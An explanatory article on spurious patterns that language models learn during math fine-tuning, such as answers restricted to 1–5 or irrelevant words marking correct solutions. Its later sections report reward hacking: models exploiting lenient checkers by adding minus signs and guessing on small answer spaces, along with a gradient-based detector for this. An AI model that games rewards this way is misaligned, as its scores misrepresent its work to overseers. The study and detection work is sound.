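# Spurious patterns learned when language models are fine-tuned on math problems

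## Fine-tuning on math problems and the patterns it can pick up by accident

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a chosen set of examples, and developers use it to make models better at math. The model learns from whatever the examples have in common, some of which may have nothing to do with math. For example, every answer in the training set might lie between 1 and 5, or the correct solutions might all contain an irrelevant word that the incorrect ones lack. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, or spurious pattern. A model may rely on such a pattern instead of doing the arithmetic, in which case it would score well on test problems that share the pattern and fail on those that do not.

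### How a model learns from math problems

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds that nobody wants from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its replies.

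Fine-tuning shifts a model's pretrained parameters to make responses like those in a new dataset more likely. Because this dataset is much smaller than the pretraining data, a quirk in how someone assembled it can affect a large share of the fine-tuning examples. Four common methods differ in the information they give the model.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply problems with good solutions and train the model to reproduce every token of each solution, including filler words as well as numbers. Pretraining uses the same objective on different text. The SFT data contains no bad solutions.

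Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Unlike older methods, DPO does not require training a separate model to score responses or running reinforcement learning against those scores. Because the model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected responses, it can pick up any consistent difference, whether that is sound arithmetic or a stray word.

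Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses labeled good or bad, rather than on pairs. It makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about how people weigh gains and losses. A developer can split each DPO pair into two KTO examples.

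Reinforcement learning with checked answers uses only problems and their correct answers, without example solutions. The model writes its own solution, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one. The model receives a fixed reward for a match and nothing otherwise, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In *Tülu 3*, an openly documented training recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied SFT, then DPO, then this method to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. A model could pick up patterns at any of these stages, but which ones depends on the stage. In the last stage, it can't learn an irrelevant word directly from example solutions because it sees none, but it can still learn that answers fall in a narrow range if all the rewarded ones do.

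### GSM8K and the grading of answers

Much of the research on math fine-tuning uses GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. Human contractors wrote the problems, along with solutions in their own words. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

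*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one of the training problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the problem is to find how many she sold in all. The solution first calculates May's sales, 48 / 2 = 24, then adds the two months, 48 + 24 = 72, and ends with the answer, 72.

Lambert and colleagues grade a response by comparing its last number with the reference answer, so a response to Natalia's problem passes if its last number is 72, whatever comes before it. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning and still count as correct. A correct solution can also fail if the model adds a remark with a different number at the end. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, Lambert and colleagues saw some scores rise by up to 10 points when they accepted more answer formats. Accuracy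 can therefore change after fine-tuning without a change in the model's ability to calculate.

### What makes a pattern spurious

A spurious pattern occurs alongside correct answers in the training set but does not make them correct. The test is to change the pattern and check whether correctness also changes. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) calls a correlation between two variables causal if changing one also changes the other. It gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, so the correlation is not causal.

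The same test works on the problem about Natalia's clips. Deleting an irrelevant word from a correct solution, or inserting it into a wrong one, doesn't change whether the solution is correct. Replacing 72 with 4, to bring the answer into the range from 1 to 5, makes the answer false. Changing the arithmetic does change whether the solution is correct. Researchers use the term "core feature" for correct reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

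Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If the task were to rate products with one to five stars, a model would be right to answer only with numbers from 1 to 5.

Most spurious patterns get into the data by accident. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that responses to math prompts in the SFT data for Tülu 3 often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. The researchers found the pattern by using a tool to tag 10,000 of the training examples with thousands of human-readable features, then looking for features of prompts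 and responses that occurred together unexpectedly.

The pattern's presence in the dataset doesn't show that a model has learned it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with new prompts and found that Tülu 3 does produce the phrase, most readily when a problem has several parts and a character in it, and to some extent even when the problem is about coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, never does. Tülu 3 had therefore learned the pattern. But a polite phrase at the end of a solution need not affect the solution, and this finding doesn't suggest that Tülu 3 made math errors because of it.

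A developer should worry when a model acts on a spurious pattern, meaning that the pattern determines its answer. Suppose a model has trained on problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5. It may now give small numbers somewhat more probability than before and still write 72 for Natalia's clips, because the line "48 + 24 =" makes 72 far more probable than anything else. That model has learned the pattern without acting on it, but if it writes 4, it has acted on it. A learned rule that relies on a spurious pattern instead of solving the problem is a shortcut. Counting examples in the training data will show that the pattern is there, but finding out whether the model follows it requires a problem on which the pattern and the arithmetic give different answers.

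### From sentence labels to worked solutions

The idea developed from work on a simpler task, natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A model can correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" without working out who paid whom, because every content word in the second sentence also appears in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models relied on this overlap. In the standard training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They then built a test on which the rule, and two stricter versions of it, often fail. For example, swapping the judge and the actor in the first sentence removes the implication but keeps the same words. Four models that did well on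 the ordinary test mostly got under 10% right on the cases where the rules give the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Later work uses the term "counterexamples" for training examples like those 261, in which following the pattern gives the wrong result. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) attributed pretrained models' better performance to a small number of counterexamples. Where counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

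Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many known failures in machine learning are cases of shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognizes cows in pastures but misses them on a beach has learned to detect grass. The test examples in a standard benchmark come from the same source as the training examples and carry the same patterns, so a model can score well with either the shortcut or the intended solution. Training does little to prevent shortcuts, because it favors any rule that reduces error on the examples, and the shortcut is often easier to learn.

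Recent models still have this problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes language models that associate the grammatical form of an instruction with a subject area, sometimes so strongly that the association overrides what the instruction means. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that incidental patterns in fine-tuning data cause unwanted behavior in models as capable as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, such as rejecting true facts when a question comes in a particular format.

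The older results on language inference may not carry over to math word problems. An inference model outputs one of three labels, and the word-overlap rule is enough to determine which. Knowing that the answer to a math problem lies between 1 and 5 still leaves five whole numbers, so something else has to determine the choice. The model also writes out its steps before the final number, and its accuracy depends heavily on them. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the answer, the share of problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. For a shortcut to determine the answer, either the final number has to contradict the steps before it or the steps themselves have to be wrong.

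A worked solution can also contain the irrelevant word alongside correct reasoning, so the word's presence in a model's output is weak evidence that the model has stopped calculating. By contrast, a single label that follows the overlap rule is wrong whenever the rule conflicts with the meaning of the sentences.

### An experiment with planted patterns

The most direct test of this on math problems is by Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a paper for a workshop on shortcut learning, they planted the patterns themselves, so they knew exactly which pattern each dataset contained and how often it appeared. Their definition of a spurious feature is causal, like the one above.

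They worked with three kinds of task: mathematical reasoning, instruction-following under constraints (where a response must meet explicit requirements), and answering questions from a document. They set up nine datasets, each with its own pattern, and made two versions of each, with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They fine-tuned three models on every version, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using SFT, DPO and KTO separately. This produced 162 fine-tuned models, or checkpoints. They did not test reinforcement learning with checked answers.

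All three were instruct models, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Lambert and colleagues measured the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instruct model at 83.4% on GSM8K and the 70-billion one at 93.7%. Models like these do not need the new training data to learn arithmetic, so the experiment tests whether a pattern in that data disturbs an ability they already have. Even in the 90% datasets, one example in ten lacks the pattern, and the work on language inference suggests that a few such examples can have a large effect.

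Shuieh and colleagues sort their patterns into two categories. In "feature ambiguity", an irrelevant feature separates good responses from bad ones alongside the core feature, and the examples that contain the pattern don't show which feature matters. The irrelevant word that appears only in correct solutions is an example, because a model could tell good solutions from bad ones either by checking the arithmetic or by looking for the word. In "distributional narrowness", the training examples are correct but cover only a small part of the task, such as math problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5.

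## Restricted answer range: training answers that all lie between 1 and 5

Shuieh and colleagues altered math problems so that every spurious example has a correct answer between 1 and 5. The example they print is a GSM8K problem about baseball cards with an extra sentence at the end.

Janessa has 4 cards, gets 13 from her father and orders 36 more, for a total of 4 + 13 + 36 = 53. She throws away 4 in bad shape, leaving 53 - 4 = 49, and gives 29 to her brother Dexter. She keeps 49 - 29 = 20, which is the answer to the original problem. The extra sentence adds a division by 20.0, so the final answer is 20 / 20 = 1.

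Nothing in this example is false. The spurious pattern appears only across many examples, whose final answers all lie between 1 and 5. The earlier numbers (53, 49 and 20) are ordinary for GSM8K, so the model still trains on normal arithmetic, but with a small result.

### Four rules that fit the data

Several rules fit the training data. A model could learn to guess a number from 1 to 5, which is what Shuieh and colleagues worry about. It could learn to expect a division at the end of every solution, since a division brings the altered answer into the range. It could solve problems as usual but prefer small answers when unsure. Or it could solve each problem as written, including any extra instruction.

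These rules give different results on new problems. Suppose the answer to an ordinary problem is 41, and a variant adds an instruction to multiply the answer by 2.

| Rule | Plain problem (correct answer 41) | With "multiply by 2" (correct answer 82) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a number from 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Expect a closing division | 41 divided by something, e.g. 41 / 20 = 2.05 | A division in place of the multiplication, or after it |
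| Prefer small answers when unsure | 41 if the model is confident, otherwise 1 to 5 | 82 if the model is confident, otherwise 1 to 5 |
| Solve the problem | 41 | 82 |

A preference for small answers when unsure would be the hardest to notice, because it would change the model's answers only on problems it finds difficult, many of which it would have missed anyway. This shortcut would therefore reduce accuracy only a little.

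The rules also differ in how much they help during training. Guessing evenly among five whole numbers is right 20% of the time, but a model that has already written "20 / 20 =" doesn't need to guess. In SFT, the model predicts each token of a solution from the correct steps before it, so knowing the range would barely improve its predictions. The range would help more when earlier steps are missing or wrong, but complete, correct solutions don't include such cases.

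### What else the altered examples contain

The sentence about dividing by 20 shrinks the answer, but it also marks the problem as altered. If the unaltered problems in the dataset have no such sentence, they contradict the rule "always answer with a number from 1 to 5" but not the narrower rule "answer with a number from 1 to 5 when the problem ends with an instruction to divide". A model could learn the narrower rule from thousands of altered problems and still answer unaltered ones normally.

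The divisor also narrows the range of possible answers before the division. If the final answer must lie between 1 and 5, a divisor of 20 means that the earlier answer lies between 20 and 100. In the printed example, the earlier answer is exactly 20, so a model could copy the divisor and write 1 without solving the baseball card problem. How well this would work on the other problems depends on how Shuieh and colleagues chose the divisors, which we can't tell from a single example.

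Shuieh and colleagues don't say whether the test problems also had an added instruction, only that they tested on "wider distributions than those seen in training". If the test problems were plain, a model that had learned to write small numbers after an instruction to divide would lose no accuracy. If the test problems included extra instructions, practice at following such instructions could have raised scores. The modest accuracy changes they report for this dataset therefore don't show which rule the models learned.

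In the printed example, the rejected response used for DPO and KTO stops before the final number. The clearest difference is that only the preferred response is finished, so a model may learn from this pair to complete its calculations, which would help on any math problem. A rejected response ending in 20 would have given the model more reason to prefer small numbers, while one ending in 3 would have given it none, since both answers would have been in the range. The rest of the dataset may look different from this one pair.

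### Larger numbers lower accuracy anyway

A model's lower accuracy on problems with large answers than on those with small answers is weak evidence of a range shortcut, because many models do worse on larger numbers even without fine-tuning on data that contains a spurious pattern.

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured this with 100 GSM8K problems whose numbers all had one or two digits. They replaced the numbers with random ones at six levels, ranging from the same length as the originals to between 1 million and 10 million, without changing the wording. When a model got a problem wrong, they had GPT-4o translate its reasoning into a program and ran it. If the program produced the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number.

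Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the same size as the smallest model that Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned, made such errors on 1.9% of problems when the numbers kept their original length. This rose to 25.1% for numbers between 100 and 1,000, and to 68.8% for the largest numbers. Its reasoning errors rose much less, from 14.5% to 19.4%. The model could do most of the arithmetic in isolation. When Shrestha and colleagues separately gave it 1,480 calculations that it had gotten wrong in word problems with three-digit numbers, it missed only 127.

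Researchers have disagreed about how much number size matters in tests that aren't designed to vary it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that rewrites GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and many models scored lower on it. The paper argued that the new numbers were close enough to the old ones for arithmetic to matter little. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new numbers were systematically larger. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only 8. Larger numbers predicted lower accuracy in 4 of those 8, and accounting for number size made the change insignificant in half of the 8. Number size stopped mattering when the models wrote code and a computer did the calculation.

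Długosz and colleagues retested only older open models with under 30 billion parameters, and stronger models are steadier. Shrestha and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini miscalculated at most 2 problems in 100 at any level. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that, when reasoning step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which varies names and numbers in several languages, found Gemini 3.0 Flash more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no consistent benefit from model size alone.

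A small model is best compared with the same model before it trained on the restricted range. Its wrong answers also help distinguish miscalculations from guesses. When the correct answer is large, a miscalculation usually still gives a large number, while a model that guesses from the training range will write a number from 1 to 5.

### Reinforcement learning when few answers are possible

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, which Shuieh and colleagues did not cover, a narrow range creates a different problem because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a solved problem. With only five possible answers, a guess earns the reward one time in five, whereas it almost never would if the answer could be any number.

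Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, wrote down how often this happens. Suppose that a model's reasoning on a question with *n* options is flawed. Its chance of picking the right option anyway is

(1 - λ)*s* + λ/*n*

Here λ is the weight of pure guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason, for example because the others are obviously wrong. The share of all responses that are rewarded despite flawed reasoning is this probability times the share of responses with flawed reasoning. With five options, pure guessing (λ = 1) and flawed reasoning in 40% of responses, it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Adding options reduces only the guessing term. Reducing *s* requires wrong options that a model with flawed reasoning is likely to choose.

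Guo and colleagues found that both the number of options and the choice of wrong options in training affected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.6% on ten-option questions after training on ten options, but only 52.4% after training on versions cut down to two. With two-option training, it scored 53.2% when the wrong option was the most tempting one and 49.4% when it was the least tempting. The researchers suggest that models adapt to the number of options they train on. The same might happen with a restricted range of numbers, although word problems, unlike multiple-choice questions, don't show the model a list of possible answers.

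Whether guessing becomes more common during training depends on how much reward the model can earn by trying to solve the problems. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this for answers that always earn a reward. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. In one of their settings, grade-school math, the model can try to solve a problem or answer "I don't know". Abstaining always earns a reward *b*, while an attempt earns *r* if it is correct, which happens with probability *p*. Their simplest prediction is that the model keeps trying if *pr* is greater than *b*. The small model they used was right on 70.1% of the training problems when it answered, so with *r* = 1 it should keep trying as long as abstaining earns less than about 0.70. Across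 seven conditions in math, code and logic, the model never gave up on honest attempts in a run where *pr* exceeded *b*. It also kept trying in some runs where *pr* was slightly below *b*, because it got better at the task before it could settle on the answer that always earns a reward.

The derivation compares average rewards, so it can be extended to guessing. If a correct answer earns 1, a guess among five numbers earns 0.2 on average. Training should therefore favor guessing only on problems the model solves less than 20% of the time. The Llama 3.1 instruct models already solve most of GSM8K, so they would usually earn much more by solving the problem. On the few problems they nearly always get wrong, training would favor guessing from the range, which would teach them to prefer small answers when unsure.

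This habit would be fairly harmless if it affected only the hard problems, but it might affect others too. Bottman and Oblomkov found that training on one kind of item also shifts a model's answers on other kinds. When they gave two code models a very large reward for finding bugs in faulty programs, the models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy. Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment on math problems with a restricted answer range.

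Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on math problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The models kept their reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the result. In one example about arranging books, the steps end with 57,600 × 2 = 115,200 and the model answers -115,200. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, instead accepted any number divisible by 5, and found that models taking this shortcut tended to settle on their answer early in the reasoning. A shortcut based on the size or form of a number can therefore determine the final answer even when the model writes out a full solution. But these checkers always rewarded the shortcut. When the training answers simply fall in a restricted range, a small number that is wrong gets no reward, so the incentive to use the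 shortcut is much weaker.

### A study of guessing on logic questions

The closest experiment on small answer ranges uses logic questions. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the term "finite-answer-space loopholes" for tasks with so few possible answers that a model can earn rewards by chance. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on 1,000 questions from AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. The model could, for example, learn to pick whichever option is most often correct in the training data.

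Accuracy rose sharply on the training questions but stagnated on the test questions. The model went through the training data only once, so memorizing answers probably did not cause the rise. By step 30, near the end of training, the researchers classified 78.3% of responses as reward hacking, meaning the model earned its reward without properly solving the problem.

The 78.3% figure depends on the labeling method. GPT-5 read the reasoning behind each correct answer and counted it as hacking if it contained a material error, a missed case or an unjustified leap. A response would also get this label if the model tried to solve the puzzle, made a mistake and reached the right option by luck. The figure therefore measures how often flawed reasoning was rewarded, and the share of deliberate guesses could be much lower. Counting how often the model picked each option would test more directly whether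 it had learned to favor one.

The detector, GRIFT, uses the model's parameters instead of judging the text of each response. For each response, it calculates the gradient, which describes how the parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. The method assumes that guessing and solving involve different computations and so produce different gradients, even if the written reasoning looks similar. A full gradient has billions of entries, so GRIFT uses only the five layers that change the model's internal representation the most. It adds a small set of extra parameters to those layers, calculates the gradient for these alone, and compresses the result into a "fingerprint" of 1,024 numbers.

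GRIFT then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. The clustering doesn't show which cluster contains the hacking, so a strong language model, used in place of a human expert, reads the 16 most typical responses from each and labels them. GRIFT scores every other response by how close its fingerprint is to the center of each cluster.

On AR-LSAT, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines the share of hacking labels that are correct with the share of hacking cases the detector catches. A test that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer scored about 60%, and a 72-billion-parameter model that read the responses scored about 40%. GRIFT's score fell from 83% early in training to 77% at step 25. By then the fingerprints had begun to form three groups, and GRIFT looks for only two.

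Wang, Pham and colleagues also used GRIFT to repair the model. They stopped reinforcement learning early, when test accuracy was 45.6%, and had the model answer the training questions again. They kept the responses with correct answers, removed those that GRIFT flagged, and used the rest for SFT. Test accuracy rose to 53.5%, whereas it was 44.3% when reinforcement learning continued. Part of the gain came from the extra SFT, since using a random selection of correct responses gave 48.3%. The test set has only 230 questions, so the drop from 45.6% to 44.3% is three questions, too few to show that rewarding guesses made the model worse. The difference between GRIFT and random selection is 12 questions, which is better evidence that removing lucky answers from the training data helps.

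## Word inclusion: correct solutions that share an irrelevant word

In another of their math datasets, Shuieh and colleagues tied correctness to vocabulary rather than answer size. The chosen solutions contain "the", "number" or "in", and the rejected ones do not. The researchers don't state how they made these pairs, but an invented example shows the idea. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, and the problem is to find how many are left.

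| Response | Invented solution |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The trays hold 6 × 8 = 48 rolls, which leaves 48 - 30 = 18. |
| Rejected | Six trays hold 6 × 8 = 48 rolls, which leaves 48 - 30 = 28. |

The chosen solution has both the right subtraction and the word "the", which makes the pair a case of feature ambiguity.

Words such as "the" and "number" normally have little to do with correctness. In the baseball card pair from the restricted-range data, the rejected response contains both words and the chosen one contains neither. Building a dataset in which such words always go with correct solutions requires selecting or rewriting solutions, which may introduce other differences. An English solution without "the" or "in" is likely to be short or to consist mostly of equations. If many of the rejected solutions look like that, a model could learn to prefer full sentences, and favor the word only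 because full sentences tend to contain it.

### What a model could learn from the word

The simplest thing a model could learn from this dataset is to write the word more often. It would have little to learn, because "the" and "in" are among the most common words in English and "number" is common in math. An instruct model will already use at least one of them in most of its solutions. In SFT, where the model sees only the chosen solutions, this dataset would be much like any other.

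A model could also learn to judge solutions by whether they contain "the". Swapping the first words of the baker solutions gives a correct one without "the" ("Six trays" and 18) and a wrong one with it ("The trays" and 28). A model that judges by the word would rank the wrong one higher, which would be a serious fault if developers use the model to compare solutions. But a model that writes its own solutions can follow the same rule by including "the" and still subtract correctly.

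Judging by the word could indirectly limit what the model learns from DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the word alone puts a pair in the right order, the model learns less from the arithmetic in that pair. It would then miss an improvement rather than lose an ability it had before.

Finally, the model might learn nothing new about words and only become a little better at telling right arithmetic from wrong. All of these outcomes can produce the same solution to a new problem, one that contains "the" and ends with 18. A rise in how often the model writes "the" would be better evidence that it had learned the pattern.

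Every problem has a correct solution that contains "the", so a model could follow the word rule on every problem without making a mistake. The restricted range, however, limits the answer itself. The answer to the baker problem is not a number from 1 to 5, so a model that keeps to the range must get it wrong.

### One token can settle a label

In classification, the model's whole output is one label from a short list. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested how much a single token can influence that label. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Where the original model has a weight matrix *W*, the fine-tuned model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains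 about 16.8 million weights, whereas LoRA trains only 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

The researchers used four datasets, including one of film reviews to classify as negative or positive. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training examples of one class only. They varied the share of that class's examples that received these tokens (0% to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points), the number of tokens inserted (from one to 10% of the text's length), the tokens' position, and the LoRA rank. Most of the models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters.

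The clearest result comes from 25,000 test reviews, all containing a date regardless of class. The table shows how models with a LoRA rank of 64 classified them.

| Training data | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| One date in every negative review | 24,686 | 314 |
| One date in every positive review | 512 | 24,488 |

Half of these test reviews are negative, so a model that labels 24,686 of them negative can be right on at most 51%. The model based its labels almost entirely on the date instead of the content of the review. The exact date hardly mattered. Mateos Salles (2026) explains in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* that different reviews usually received different dates, so the models had learned to respond to dates in general.

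The researchers measured the effect of the share of marked reviews by comparing accuracy on unmarked test reviews with accuracy on test reviews marked as in training, where the date indicates the correct class. A model that relies on the date scores higher on the marked reviews. With one token per marked review, the effect was strongest when at least half of the class had a token. At lower shares, the date was useful less often, but it still always indicated the correct class in training because no review from the other class had one.

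The effect of the rank depended on how many tokens the researchers inserted. When they inserted one HTML tag in half of the reviews of one class, the gap for a 335-million-parameter model grew from 0.7 percentage points at rank 1 to 2.8 at rank 64. The gap grew similarly with country names but shrank slightly with dates, from 4.2 to 3.6. When the tokens made up 10% of the text, a higher rank generally reduced the gap on film reviews. It fell from 20.1 to 7.0 points for the smallest model, but only from 0.95 to 0.85 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

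A model that already classifies nearly every unmarked review correctly can gain little accuracy from the token, so a small gap doesn't show that the model ignores it. Putting the date on reviews of the wrong class, as in the table above, is a better test.

Mateos Salles suggests an explanation for the two opposite effects of rank. A date shifts the model's internal representation of a review in roughly the same direction each time, so even rank 1 can capture it. The content of reviews varies in many directions and needs a higher rank. With a single token, the shortcut is enough to keep training error low, and extra rank only strengthens it. With many tokens, the model soon has nothing more to learn from the shortcut, and a higher rank helps it learn from the content instead. Mateos Salles bases this explanation on plausible assumptions and doesn't claim to prove it. One of the assumptions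 fits the experiment poorly, because when only half of a class has a token, the shortcut can't classify the other half.

The problem also occurs without LoRA. When Sekhsaria and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of five models on film reviews, they found gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points. Using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent the problem either, since a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points with LoRA.

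Sekhsaria and colleagues chose classification because it makes spurious tokens easy to define. They call a token *t* spurious for a label *y* if *H*(*y* | *t*), the uncertainty about the label when the token is present, is far lower than for other tokens. For two equally common labels, this uncertainty is close to 1 bit for an uninformative token and 0 for one that always appears with the same label. In text generation, the next token can be any token in the vocabulary, which makes it harder to separate meaningful features from spurious ones. They left open how similar patterns affect generated text.

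Their definition applies to the word-inclusion data if *y* stands for "chosen" or "rejected". The word "the" then removes all uncertainty about the label. But a model that solves math problems outputs a solution, not a label, and knowing that the solution contains "the" gives no information about which number should follow "48 - 30 =". The date was also part of the input, so an experimenter could add it to any review, whereas in word inclusion the model has to write the word itself.

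### Whether a single word can change a worked solution

These differences suggest that a single word is less likely to corrupt a multi-step solution than a label. This argument assumes that the word carries too little information to determine the answer, that the numbers depend more on the problem and the earlier steps than on the wording, and that the word doesn't change how the model approaches the problem.

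The presence or absence of a word carries at most 1 bit of information, which is enough to choose between a negative and a positive label. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits.

The earlier steps determine the numbers more firmly in capable models than in smaller ones. After "48 - 30 =", a capable model will give 18 a very high probability whether the sentence began with "The" or "Six". Shrestha and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama on calculations it had missed within word problems. It got most of them right in isolation, which suggests that the surrounding text can affect its arithmetic.

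Written reasoning doesn't always protect a model from shortcuts either. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) examined models fine-tuned to write an explanation along with each label. Whether this made them more robust depended on the model and the task, and larger models within a family benefited more. But an explanation constrains a label less than a written calculation constrains its result. A model can write a sensible explanation and still choose the label by a shortcut, while a wrong number after "48 - 30 =" makes the equation false.

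The premise about the model's approach is the weakest. A model writes from left to right, so an early word influences everything after it. Suppose the training solutions containing "number" usually begin "Let the number of rolls be *x*" and set up an equation, while the others calculate step by step. A model that learns to write "number" more often may also start using algebra more often. If it is worse at algebra, it will fail on problems it used to solve. The word would have determined which of two methods the model used, rather than the answer itself, and 1 bit is enough to make that choice. The choice resembles classification, even when it happens inside a long solution.

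Preferring "the" could also make the model skip its working. "The number of rolls left is" normally introduces a final answer, so a model that writes this phrase too early has to produce the number without the steps. Cobbe and colleagues' result for answers without steps suggests that this could lower accuracy. But the preference might instead raise accuracy by encouraging full sentences with more explicit steps.

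*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies a related failure, in which agents learn the wrong reason to use a tool. The experiments used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 math problems and 500 search problems, with a separate run for each kind of cue. An agent has very few options when deciding whether to use a tool, so a single cue could determine its choice. However, each run had only 30 training steps and one random seed, so some differences between cues may be due to chance.

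Training can also change a model's accuracy without teaching it which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, discusses experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. One proposed explanation is that a limit on the size of each training update happened to reinforce the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. If so, changing only how a model reasons can raise its accuracy by many points.

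The gains have two other possible explanations. The test problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, whereas Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8%. Other researchers argue that the update limit has too little effect to explain the gains, and attribute them to the strength of the model. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama models improved little or got worse. The Qwen result therefore makes it plausible that a word could affect accuracy by changing the solution method, but it is weak evidence that this happened in the Llama models that Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned.

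## What it means for a shortcut to displace reasoning

Fine-tuning on data with a spurious pattern can have four outcomes, all of which can produce the same test score. The model may ignore the pattern, or it may pick it up harmlessly, for example by writing "the" more often in solutions that are still correct. The shortcut may displace reasoning, which means the model follows the shortcut on problems it would otherwise have solved. Or fine-tuning may damage the model's reasoning, so it would fail even without the shortcut.

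### Four models that score 60%

Suppose four models have trained on problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5. Each is then tested on 100 problems with answers above 5 and solves 60. The table shows what else a researcher would need to know to tell the models apart.

| Outcome | Solved before fine-tuning | Wrong answers now | Solved with the shortcut switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern ignored | 60 | 40 ordinary miscalculations | 60 |
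| Added harmlessly | 60 | 40 numbers from 1 to 5, all on problems it already missed | 60 |
| Reasoning displaced | 80 | 20 old misses, and 20 numbers from 1 to 5 on problems it used to solve | 80 |
| Reasoning damaged | 80 | 20 old misses, and 20 numbers from 1 to 5 on problems it used to solve | 60 |

The earlier score shows which models got worse. For the two that didn't, the wrong answers show whether the model learned the pattern. But wrong answers can't show whether the model's reasoning was displaced or damaged, because a model that can no longer do the arithmetic may also answer with a small number. To find out, the researcher has to remove the shortcut and check whether the model solves the 20 lost problems again.

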